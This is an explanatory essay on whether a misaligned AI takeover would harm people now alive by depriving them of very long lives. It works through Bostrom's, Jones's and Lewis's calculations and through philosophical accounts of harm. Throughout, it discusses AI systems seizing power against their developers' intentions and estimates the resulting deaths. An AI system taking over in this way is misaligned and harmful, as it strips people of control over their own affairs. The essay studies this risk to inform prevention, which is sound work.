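# Lost benefits to people alive today as a reason to prevent AI takeover

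## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A misaligned takeover is a hypothetical catastrophe in which AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. People who want to prevent one usually argue that it could kill many people, perhaps everyone, or that it could ruin humanity's long future, including all the lives that future might have held. A less familiar reason concerns only people who are alive now. If developers built advanced AI that served human interests, those people might live for centuries in good health and great wealth. A takeover would deprive them of that prospect, whether or not it killed them.

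This reason matters most when a takeover would cause few deaths and the loss to future generations is given little weight. Suppose that AI systems take over almost without bloodshed. People go on working, eating and raising children, but no human being has any further say over what happens to the world. Someone who considers only the number of deaths, and gives no weight to people who may never be born, would think this less bad than many ordinary wars. Yet it might be among the worst things that could happen to the people who live through it, if the alternative was a life many times as long and a good deal better.

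Some people may well survive an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an admittedly quick and speculative piece from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, averaged over the ways it might go, with about a 25% chance of human extinction.

### Whose lives count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only so far as it is better or worse for particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives Derek Parfit's version of the underlying intuition, that a bad act must be "bad for" someone. The utilitarianism.net article *Population Ethics* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The main rival is the total view, on which the value of a population is the number of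 people multiplied by their average well-being. On that view, two hundred people at level 5 are as good as one hundred at level 10, and a new happy person makes the world better just by existing.

Person-affecting views can leave out future generations because our choices affect who will be born. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the usual explanation. Any action with a large effect on the future also changes who has children with whom, and when, so different sperm fertilise different eggs. Two policies would therefore soon lead to entirely different sets of people being born. If existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, neither policy is better or worse for any of them. Bostrom allowed an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which are on their way to becoming particular people whatever anyone decides. Some person-affecting views do give weight to preventing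 miserable future lives, but the argument about lost benefits needs only a narrow view that counts only people alive today.

Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, define longtermism roughly as the thesis that the most important feature of what we do today is its impact on the far future. On this view, that impact matters most in ranking actions and dangers. Thornley's *Summary*, a digest of the best-known defence of longtermism, separates a claim about the value of our actions from a claim about what we ought to do. The total view leads quickly to longtermism because far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so even a small change in their chances of existing, or of living well, can outweigh anything that happens this century.

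If only existing people count, as person-affecting views hold, the case for reducing existential risk seems to collapse. EJT (2024) wrote in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* that if such views are true, the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as it can with its money and time, is probably spending far too much on existential risk. But the step from "only existing people count" to "the far future hardly matters" assumes that nobody alive today, or almost certainly nobody, will be alive in the far future. Gustafsson and Kosonen state this assumption openly in *Prudential Longtermism*, where they take the far future to begin a hundred years from now. They think it is unsafe, because even a small chance of very long life could put most of what a living person stands to gain or lose more than a hundred years away. Carl Shulman had raised a similar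 objection in *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) to the philosopher Michael Plant, who had used a person-affecting view to argue for concentrating on short-run benefits to creatures that already exist. Shulman disputed Plant's factual assumptions, on the grounds that people who already exist might live for a very long time.

### The argument step by step

Aligned AI is advanced AI that acts as the people it serves intend, whoever those people are. An AI system that obeyed only ten people would be aligned, and those ten might share its benefits with everyone or with nobody.

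Redwood Research defines misaligned takeover narrowly, as a takeover by AI systems that egregiously go against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. The definition excludes a dictator who seizes the world with obedient machines, and AI systems that grow powerful by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals. Nobody has to die in a takeover, but humans always lose power over their own affairs.

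With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Aligned AI would give people alive today far longer and better lives than they would otherwise have.
2. A misaligned takeover would deprive them of those lives, and this holds for the survivors as well as the dead.
3. To lose such a future is to suffer a harm.
4. The harm is large compared with the direct death toll, meaning the people a takeover kills or the ordinary remaining years they lose.
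5. A misaligned takeover is therefore a grave danger even on a person-affecting view.

The list is attractive because none of its claims concerns people who are not yet born. Someone who doesn't believe longtermism, or merely suspects that nobody can foresee the far future well enough to act on it, can accept every claim, though each is open to challenge.

Whether aligned AI would bring long and rich lives depends on biology, economics and politics. Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing soon enough to help people who are now forty or seventy, and the treatment would have to reach them, not just the owners of the AI. The argument holds even if none of this is certain, because losing a fair chance of a very large benefit is already a large loss.

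A takeover would end these prospects for anyone it killed, but it might not for survivors. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually command. Systems willing to use that much for human survival might conceivably use a little more to cure ageing as well, so survivors could live for centuries despite having lost their power. How much hope this offers depends on the goals such systems would have, and on what a long life is worth to people who live it entirely at someone else's discretion.

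The claim about harm is philosophically difficult because it depends on the baseline, the outcome with which one compares what happened to the survivors of a takeover. Compared with a world of aligned AI, they have lost almost everything they might have had, like someone whose lottery winnings were stolen. But if the baseline is a world in which nobody ever built advanced AI, a survivor whose daily life goes on much as before is more like someone who failed to win the lottery, which we don't ordinarily call a harm. That survivor has perhaps lost rather little, though not nothing, since losing all political power is bad in itself.

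The size of the lost benefit depends partly on how many extra years of life people could gain, how many people would gain them, and how likely that is. It also depends on whether the nine-hundredth year of a life is worth as much to the person living it as the fortieth, and on whether a forty-year-old has much reason to care about a nine-hundred-year-old who will remember hardly anything of being forty.

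Even if all of this is correct, the conclusion that AI takeover is a "grave danger" is modest. It doesn't imply that anyone should slow AI down, because people who die of old age while waiting for a safer system lose the same centuries of life that a takeover would have taken from them. Nor does it imply that people who care only about the living should rank the dangers from AI in the same order as longtermists do.

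### Bostrom's two calculations

The argument descends from Bostrom's paper of 2003, which was about catastrophes in general and did not single out AI. Most readers remember its impersonal half. Bostrom supposed that about ten billion people could live around an average star, and that the Virgo Supercluster, our cosmic neighbourhood, holds some ten trillion stars. On those figures every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. (With simulated minds in place of biological ones the figure rises to about 10^29.)

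Bostrom took this as a reason for safety rather than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. If at least a billion years of settlement are at stake, reducing the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years. A utilitarian who accepts the total view should therefore almost always put safety ahead of speed.

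Bostrom was worried about events that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An AI takeover might do neither, because the AI systems would themselves be intelligent life originating on Earth and might go on to fill the galaxy. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a human future to theirs, because the AI systems could well be conscious and have good lives. Others dispute this. The person-affecting argument does not depend on who is right, because a flourishing machine civilisation would not benefit living people whom it shut out.

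Bostrom considered the person-affecting view separately. On that view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. How bad it is depends on what those lives would otherwise have contained, and he considered two possibilities.

In one scenario, no one now living has a real chance of seeing a technologically mature future. Extinction then cuts about 40 years from each of some six billion lives (the world's population at the time), or 240 billion life-years in all. Bostrom called this a large disaster but placed it in the "same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cared only about existing people would have to compare causes to find where their effort would do the most good, and preventing extinction might or might not come first.

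In the other case, some people alive today do survive long enough to share in that future. Bostrom suggested this could happen through a technological "singularity" (a burst of extremely rapid progress) within their natural lifetimes, or through a medical breakthrough that halted and reversed ageing. Several prominent technologists thought such developments fairly likely within decades. Bostrom argued only that, because forecasts about technology have a poor record, nobody is entitled to put the probability that some people alive today will survive that long below, say, 1%.

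This is the least supported part of the case. A poor record is a good reason to be unsure, but it doesn't establish a minimum probability, and Bostrom offered the round figure of 1% without deriving it. The importance of a 1% chance also depends on how much longer people might live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses a fairly conservative figure of about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old indefinitely. A 1% chance of living that long, instead of the 40 more years a person can now expect on average, adds fewer than 14 years to the expected total. The ordinary 40 years would still be the larger part of the loss, and the chance would have to reach about 3% for the two parts to be equal. In 2003 Bostrom had a much larger benefit in mind, perhaps billions of subjective years with greatly expanded mental powers.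 A 1% chance of even one billion years adds about ten million expected years, which makes the ordinary 40 negligible.

Bostrom therefore had to ask whether access to astronomical resources would be so good for a person. He admitted that the answer is not obvious, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. Bostrom replied that future technology could turn resources into things money can't yet buy, especially more years of life and greater mental capacities, and that nobody has shown that the value of these must fall off sharply beyond some point. Because this does not prove that their value won't fall off, he made his conclusion conditional: if there is no such decline, living people have an astronomical stake in the far future, even at a low probability. Shulman later added that people whose minds ran faster would experience more subjective years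 in each calendar year, so they could live through a great many without their bodies lasting for aeons.

If living people have a stake of this kind, they want both safety and speed. A catastrophe would take away their remaining decades and their chance at everything beyond them, and Bostrom judged the lost chance to be the greater loss. Speed matters because the benefits could come too late for them. If humanity settles the stars in three hundred years, after everyone now alive has died, a total utilitarian would see a great success that came slightly late, but people alive today would get nothing from it. On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom put it, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", so the risk of dying of old age has to be weighed against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

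Whether the person-affecting perspective favours speed or caution depends on how long people can already hope to live. *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, contains the same observation that this perspective favours speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life, people who hold this view should start to fear catastrophe again. They would then be risking a real prospect of centuries of life by rushing, rather than only the usual few decades.

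Gustafsson and Kosonen later concluded that people motivated by their own long-run prospects should accept greater existential risk from AI than ordinary longtermists would, because faster progress makes them more likely to get life extension in time. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) cites medical progress and prosperity for the billions now alive as the main reason to speed AI up. In his earlier essay, however, he also judged alignment work clearly valuable to those same people in almost any scenario.

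## From the death toll to the full loss

A takeover that killed people would be worth preventing even if aligned AI had nothing to offer them. Several writers have estimated how much it would be worth spending to prevent a catastrophe of that size, counting only the years that people already alive can expect to live today. These estimates are a lower bound, and the argument about lost benefits adds what those people could have gained from aligned AI.

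### What deaths alone support

Lewis (2018) made an early and admittedly rough estimate of this loss in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. Lewis started from 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Lewis then assumed that the risk of extinction from all causes was 1% over the century, or one in 10,000 each year, and that spending a billion dollars a year would lower the century's risk to 0.99%.

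On those round numbers, a billion dollars buys a one-in-a-million chance of averting the loss. That chance is worth about 247,000 life-years, so each life-year costs roughly $4,000. Lewis also ran the model with ranges instead of single numbers and got a cost per life-year of between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is probably higher than the round numbers suggest because the cases in which the money achieves almost nothing have enormous costs per life-year, which raise the average. Lewis judged this a good buy but not the best one. The best global health programmes save life-years for less, while rich countries routinely pay more per life-year for additional health care.

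Ethical assumptions affect the result much less than guesses about risk do. One commenter on Lewis's post supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, and that an extra billion dollars of safety research would lower that chance to 9.9%. This works out to $125 per life saved, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 for a charity that distributes malaria nets. The cost per life-year is about $4, a thousandth of the figure from Lewis's round numbers, although both writers count only people alive today. The commenter's risk is ten times as high as Lewis's, and the commenter assumes that one billion dollars would do what Lewis budgeted a billion dollars a year for a century to do. Neither had much evidence about what a billion dollars would achieve.

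Another commenter doubted that an average extra year of human life is good. Lewis replied that most people in almost every country covered by the World Values Survey call themselves happy, though several poorer countries were missing from the data. The objection is stronger against the argument about lost benefits than against Lewis's own calculation, because an extra thousand years is a large loss only if those years would have been worth living.

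Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case in terms that a government could use. They put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They derive this from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley then assume such a catastrophe would kill five billion of the world's nine billion people.

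For AI, this conflates existential catastrophe with mass death. Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and a takeover that killed no one could do that. The total barely changes, because five deaths in nine is close to Redwood Research's guess of about half. But the calculation leaves out the other four-ninths of humanity, as if they could lose nothing under AI rule.

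In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) approached this question with the tools that economists use for road safety and air pollution. When US government agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value an average American life at about $10 million. On that figure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Nobody could pay that every year, but the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years. If the danger comes once in the next ten or twenty years, people can spread the payment over that time, at 5 to 10% of income a year.

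That is what complete and certain protection would be worth, and no one is selling it. Jones therefore modelled a representative person who divides income between consumption now and efforts to reduce the risk. At the end of the period the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the person enjoys the rest of life. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

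where δ is the risk, v is the value of remaining life measured in years of current consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

In the main case, Jones assumes that spending is more effective. The risk is again 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, or a life is valued at only $5 million, the best share falls to 8.3%.

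Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges: zero to 2% for the risk, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and none to all for the share of the risk that spending could remove. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65.1% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When Jones raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs that justified spending at least 1% rose to 86.5%. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these runs.

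The odds are about two to one that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified by the benefits to people alive today alone. Those odds depend on the ranges Jones chose, and there is hardly any data on the most important one, how much safety a dollar buys. But the case for spending does not depend on the far future, and so far it has not depended on the benefits of aligned AI either. Lewis noted that the estimate omitted one such benefit, "extremely long and happy lives" for some of those who survive. The commenter's figure of $125 per life also excludes any improvement in the length or quality of life from aligned AI. Jones described $10 million as conservative because it leaves out whatever AI would add to people's lives, and used the top of the range, $15 million, to allow for some of that, including greater longevity. An extra 50% is a very small allowance if aligned AI would let people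 live for centuries.

### A formula for the full loss

Five quantities are enough to state what people alive today would lose in a takeover. Let N be the number of people alive, and d the fraction of them that the takeover kills. Let V0 be the average value of a person's remaining life if nobody builds advanced AI, VA the average with aligned AI, and VT the average for those who survive a takeover. One can measure the three values in plain life-years or weight each year by how good it is.

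In these terms, the direct death toll is

N × d × V0

For the full loss, compare what everyone would have had with what is left. With aligned AI, N people have lives worth VA each. After a takeover, the dead have nothing further and the (1 − d) × N survivors have VT each. The difference is

N × [VA − (1 − d) × VT]

This loss falls on two groups, the dead and the survivors. The dead lose N × d × VA, which is their whole future with aligned AI, not just their ordinary remaining years. The survivors lose N × (1 − d) × (VA − VT), the difference between the life they might have had and the life they get. Lewis, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley had no term for the survivors' loss. Jones's model has no survivors because the catastrophe kills everyone.

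On the narrow person-affecting view, N includes only people alive today, so it shrinks as they die, and births do not add to it. Lewis pointed out that the same spending is therefore worth less if it comes ten years later. About 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate N would be about 7 or 8% lower after a decade, even though the world's population would probably have grown.

### Where 40 and 1,400 years come from

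Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence supplies values for V0 and VA. For V0, he subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. The result is a little over 40, which he rounds to 40. (Lewis did the same subtraction with slightly different inputs and got 32.5.) The method is crude because deaths in childhood lower life expectancy at birth, so someone who has already reached 30 can expect to live past 73. But a few years either way make no difference here.

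The 1,400 years is the average length of life if people kept the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties. In developed countries, that rate is between 0.05 and 0.08% a year, and most of the deaths have external causes such as accidents. Bostrom uses 0.07%. With a constant yearly risk of death m, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−mt), and the average length of life is the area under that curve, which is 1/m. Here that is 1/0.0007, or about 1,430 years, which Bostrom rounds down to 1,400.

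This average is a little misleading about a typical person's lifespan, because with a constant risk of death, a few people live for a very long time and raise the mean. Half the population would die within about 970 years, and about 7% within the first century. The average is also sensitive to small changes in the death rate. It is 2,000 years at a rate of 0.05% a year and 1,250 years at 0.08%.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because aligned AI could presumably also reduce accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out stranger possibilities, such as running a copy of someone's mind on a computer and keeping backups. That is fair for medicine, but the calculation also assumes that no war or other disaster will add to the death rate of healthy young people for more than a thousand years. An extra risk of death of one in a thousand per year, barely noticeable in an ordinary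 lifetime, would lower the average to less than 600 years. The calculation also assumes that the treatment works and that everyone now alive gets it immediately. The 1,400 years are best read as the value of one clearly defined success rather than a forecast.

### A worked example

Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that a takeover kills half of them, in line with Redwood Research's guess, and that the survivors live lives of ordinary length and quality, so that VT and V0 are both 40 years. The assumption about survivors is a placeholder that ignores any harm from living under the rule of machines and any benefit from medicine the machines might provide.

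The direct death toll is 8.2 billion × 0.5 × 40, or 164 billion life-years. The full loss, compared with aligned AI, is 8.2 billion × (1,400 − 0.5 × 40), or about 11.3 trillion life-years, which is 69 times the direct toll. The 4.1 billion people who die lose 5.7 trillion of those life-years, and the 4.1 billion survivors lose 5.6 trillion.

The table changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter. Every row keeps N at 8.2 billion and V0 at 40 years, and all results are in life-years. Aligned AI gives people 1,400 years in every row except the last. The final column compares the takeover with a world where nobody ever builds advanced AI.

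| What the takeover does | Direct death toll | Loss against aligned AI | Loss against no advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half die; survivors live ordinary lives | 164 billion | 11.3 trillion | 164 billion |
| Nobody dies; everyone lives an ordinary life | 0 | 11.2 trillion | 0 |
| Everyone dies | 328 billion | 11.5 trillion | 328 billion |
| Half die; survivors' lives are worth half as much | 164 billion | 11.4 trillion | 246 billion |
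| Half die; survivors live 1,400 years | 164 billion | 5.7 trillion | a gain of 5.4 trillion |
| Half die; aligned AI would have given only 60 years | 164 billion | 328 billion | 164 billion |

If survivors get only ordinary lives, a takeover that kills nobody loses 11.2 trillion life-years compared with aligned AI, and one that kills everybody loses 11.5 trillion, less than 3% more. On these inputs, the death rate therefore makes little difference to the loss. How long the survivors live matters far more. If they get the same 1,400 years that aligned AI would have given them, the loss falls by half.

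The last row shows how much the figure of 69 depends on the assumed gain in lifespan. If aligned AI cured many diseases but did not affect ageing, and people gained 20 years on average instead of 1,360, the full loss would be only twice the death toll. Bostrom considers the same modest case. The additional loss would still be worth counting, but it would not transform the argument.

The ratio is also a poor guide to how much worse one takeover is than another, because it rises as the death toll, its denominator, falls. It is 35 if everyone dies, 69 if half die, and infinite if nobody does. The loss in life-years is a more useful number.

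If the loss is 35 or 69 times as large, the spending justified to prevent it rises by a smaller factor. In Jones's main case, making a life 35 times as valuable and changing nothing else raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP a year to roughly half, a little more than three times as much. Spending rises by less than the value of a life because it can remove at most half of the risk in that model, each further dollar reduces the risk by less, and each further cut in consumption hurts people more. Whether 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40 to the person who lives them is a separate question, as is whether to discount years far in the future.

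In the fifth row, a takeover that kills 4.1 billion people and gives everyone else 1,400 years counts as a large improvement over a world that never builds advanced AI. If half of humanity died, the total would break even if the survivors' remaining lives doubled, from 40 years to 80. Most people would find this monstrous, because a sum of life-years lets one person's gain make up for another person's death. Bostrom's model does the same. He notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die, so a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of the population.

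The total of life-years is easier to defend as a description of each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die. Someone with an even chance of dying now or living another 1,400 years has an expected 700 years ahead, and might rationally prefer that to a normal remaining lifespan of 40 years. But being willing to take a gamble doesn't give someone the right to impose it on others, and the total contains no information about who agreed to it.

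### The choice of baseline

In the first row of the table, the loss from the same takeover is either 11.3 trillion or 164 billion life-years, depending only on the baseline. The same people die and the same people survive in both columns.

A line of algebra shows where the difference comes from. The full loss against aligned AI is equal to

N × [V0 − (1 − d) × VT] + N × (VA − V0)

The first part is the loss relative to a world without advanced AI. The second is what people would gain if that world got aligned AI. In the example, this gain is 8.2 billion × 1,360, or about 11.15 trillion life-years. It doesn't depend on d or VT, so it is the same whether the takeover is bloody or gentle. People also miss out on exactly this amount if nobody ever builds advanced AI. Measured against aligned AI, permanently giving up on advanced AI is therefore almost as bad for people alive today as a takeover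 that kills half of them.

The right comparison depends on what someone is deciding. Suppose a person assumes that advanced AI is coming and is deciding how much effort to put into making it safe. Jones considers this question, assuming that "A.I. will be developed" and asking what to spend on reducing the danger. If the effort succeeds, people get aligned AI instead of a takeover, so aligned AI is the proper baseline. In the worked example, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to aligned AI is worth 113 billion life-years to people now alive, compared with 1.6 billion when counting deaths alone.

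A world that avoids a takeover may still fail to get the benefits, so VA should be replaced with the average over everything that could happen once the takeover is averted. If people have a 10% chance of 1,400 years and otherwise live out their ordinary 40, the average is 176 years and the loss is about 8 times the death toll. With Bostrom's 2003 minimum of 1%, the loss is less than twice the toll.

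Deciding whether to build advanced AI at all requires the other baseline, because the alternative is a world without it. In Bostrom's simplest version of the choice, either nobody ever builds superintelligence and people have 40 years left on average, or somebody builds it at once, and everyone dies with probability p and otherwise has 1,400 years left. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if p is below about 97%. If survivors gain only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%. This comparison covers only life expectancy and leaves out how people feel about risk and the option of building the same thing later and more safely.

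Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone. That follows only if the survivors live long enough to make up for all the deaths, which is the same trade that looked objectionable in the table. If half of humanity dies and the rest live ordinary lives, the limit is 98.6%.

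Economists have asked the same question and reached quite different results. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, look for the level of risk at which a benevolent planner would be indifferent between a world with transformative AI and one without it. In their model, the reward for taking the risk is faster growth, and so higher consumption. Under one assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the planner would accept at most a 0.0028% chance of immediate extinction, or about one in 36,000.

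Most of the gap between 0.0028% and 97% comes from the kind of reward. People who are already comfortable gain less and less from each addition to their income, so even great wealth compensates poorly for a risk of death. Extra years of life are different. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), an earlier paper by Jones, asked whether to accept a one-off risk of extinction in return for 10% annual growth. It found that quite large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes a summary of that paper, which explains that gains from lower mortality are "in the same units" as the risk. The case for lost benefits also depends on this, since nearly all of the 11.3 trillion is extra time, and it includes no money.

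Bostrom stresses that a world without advanced AI is dangerous too, because ageing and disease would keep killing people and other new technologies bring their own risks. V0 is also not fixed at 40. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years without advanced AI, the full loss in the worked example would be 34 times the death toll instead of 69.

Either baseline works for making a decision if it is used for every option. Measured against aligned AI, never building the technology loses 11.15 trillion life-years for certain, while building it loses 11.3 trillion with probability p. Building is better for people alive today if p is below 98.6%, the same limit as before. It is a mistake to mix the two baselines. A campaigner who counts a takeover as a loss of 1,400 years per person, but a permanent ban as no loss, has measured the takeover against aligned AI and the ban against the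 present. An enthusiast makes the opposite mistake by counting all those lost centuries against a ban but only the deaths in a takeover. Both errors are easy to make because each number is correct on its own. A temporary delay is harder to assess, since some people would die during it but the rest might still get aligned AI at the end.

The baseline matters most when we are comparing how bad a takeover would be with another disaster, rather than choosing what to do. Compare a takeover that kills no one with a war that kills 80 million people and leaves everyone else's prospects unchanged. Relative to a world without advanced AI, the war takes 3.2 billion life-years, and the takeover takes none if people go on living as they do now. Relative to a world with aligned AI, each person who dies in the war loses 1,400 years instead of 40, for a total of 112 billion life-years. The takeover takes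 11.15 trillion, about a hundred times as many, because it denies the benefits of aligned AI to all 8.2 billion people rather than to 80 million.

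## Whether missing a future benefit counts as being harmed

In a bloodless takeover, people lose 11.15 trillion life-years that nobody has had and nobody can yet provide. A survivor who works, grows old and dies at 80 may keep everything they ever owned, apart from a say in how the world is run. Calling that person the victim of a great harm assumes that missing something one never had can be a harm.

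Suppose that Ruth is 40 and can expect to live to 80. A laboratory has found a drug that stops ageing and will release it to everyone on Monday. It would give Ruth another 1,400 years on average. On Sunday an arsonist burns down the laboratory with all its stocks and records, and nobody ever works out how to make the drug again. In a second version of the story, there is no fire and no drug, because twenty years earlier a government refused to fund the research that would have produced it. Ruth lives the same life in both versions and dies at 80. Most people would say that the arsonist did something terrible to her, but far fewer would say so of the government.

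### The comparative and deprivation accounts

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Klocksiem defends this definition in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022). Carlson thinks it has serious problems, but in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* calls it probably the most widely held account of harm. The definition doesn't depend on how well off the person was beforehand, so on this account Ruth is harmed equally in both versions of the story, as long as the research would have led to the drug.

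The philosopher Fred Feldman turned the comparison into a formula, which Draper quotes in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death* (1999). The value of an event for a person is the value of the life they lead if it happens, minus the value of the life they lead if it doesn't. Feldman imagined dying in an accident on a flight to Europe. If his life is worth 500 if it ends there and 1,100 if it continues into retirement, the accident has a value of −600. If value is measured in years of life, an accident that killed Ruth in a world without the drug would have a value of −40. The fire has a value of −1,360, although she is unhurt the next morning.

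Feldman's example applies the deprivation account of death. Nagel (1970) argued in *Death* that being dead is not an unpleasant condition, so if death is bad for people, it must be because of the good things it takes from them. Keats, who died at 25, lost many years that Tolstoy, who died at 82, lived. On this account, the loss counts whether or not anyone minds it. Nagel described an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant and a few wishes that a custodian can satisfy. We pity him because of what he could have been, even though he is happy. A survivor of an AI takeover who never learns what aligned AI could have offered might be just as untroubled, but that would not show that the survivor had lost nothing.

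Nagel extended the account to very long lives. He wrote that if people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that as things are it may just be "a more widespread tragedy".

McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, objected that this makes the loss depend on whatever futures we can imagine. We can imagine terrible futures as easily as wonderful ones, and a death that spares someone a terrible future would be good. McMahan instead compared a death with what would in fact have happened if the person had not died. On this view, someone who dies of extreme old age loses little, because something else would soon have killed them. In a footnote, McMahan set aside possible worlds in which medicine arrests ageing, as too unlike the actual one. That was reasonable in 1988, but it would not be in Ruth's case, where the world without the fire differs from the actual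 world by one match and the drug goes on sale there on Monday. The deprivation account covers lost centuries of life, but only if the medicine was a real prospect.

### The Epicurean denial

Epicurus thought that death was nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument, starting from the claim that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad in themselves. Anything else is good or bad for people only if it causes them to have such experiences. Being dead is not an experience and doesn't cause any, because the dead no longer exist, so it is neither good nor bad for them.

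Epicurus's argument applies to survivors too, because nearly all the years that Ruth misses would have come after she dies at 80. If he is right, the fire doesn't harm her by shortening her life, but only through the aching joints and other pains of old age that the drug would have prevented. Almost all of the 11.15 trillion would then disappear from the calculation.

The weakest step is the claim that things are bad for us only if they cause bad experiences. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if it brings no pleasure. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that making someone unconscious during a joyful occasion is bad for them because of what they miss. If missing a joyful afternoon can be bad for someone, it is hard to see why missing a thousand years of life could not be.

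McMahan also offers a compromise to anyone who still finds Epicurus convincing. Perhaps death is not bad for the person who dies, but going on living can still be good for that person, and death is regrettable because it rules this out. Someone who wants to use Ruth's loss in a person-affecting argument can't accept this compromise. As McMahan notes, it makes a death bad in the same way as the failure of a happy person to come into existence, and person-affecting views depend on treating the two differently. They need McMahan's other answer, which is to reject the Epicurean argument outright because death, unlike never existing, always happens to an actual person and can take away goods that person would have had.

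Philosophers also disagree about when the loss occurs. The philosopher Ben Bradley argues that death makes people worse off during the time when they would have been enjoying the goods it took from them. On his view, Ruth would be worse off from the age of 80 until about 1,440, although she would be dead for all of that time. Critics reply that a dead person, like a block of concrete, has no level of well-being to compare with anything. On Feldman's view, Ruth's whole life contains less good than it would have contained, and this is true without being true at any particular time, which avoids the difficulty. The argument about lost benefits also compares whole lives, so it doesn't depend on when the loss occurs.

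### What would have happened instead

Comparing what happened with what would have happened requires a clear idea of the alternative. In McMahan's example, Ivan shoots a cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade, but if Ivan had missed, Boris would have killed the officer a few seconds later. If we imagine away only Ivan's shot, we reach the absurd conclusion that the officer lost only a few seconds of life. McMahan therefore imagines away the entire chain of causes that led to the death, including the Crimean War, and asks how the officer would have fared.

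In the case of an AI takeover, this procedure removes the AI systems as well as their seizure of power. The survivors' loss then depends on what people would have done without those systems. If another developer would soon have built aligned AI, survivors have lost centuries of life. If nobody knew how to build AI safely, they may have lost much less.

McMahan intended the procedure for judging how unfortunate someone was overall, and recommended a narrower comparison for making decisions. Doctors deciding whether to prevent a haemorrhage in a man dying of cancer should consider how he would live with the cancer, rather than how he would have lived without it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who can still correct a dangerous flaw in an AI system should compare a takeover with what the corrected system would do. Thieme's *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* similarly revises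 the comparative account to give priority to the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises.

Adam Wingårdh makes a more radical objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that the victim would not have been. Ruth's case is a good example, because people would still die in accidents even with the drug. At the death rate Bostrom uses, 0.07% a year, about 3% of them would die within 40 years, and there may be no fact about whether Ruth would have been one of them.

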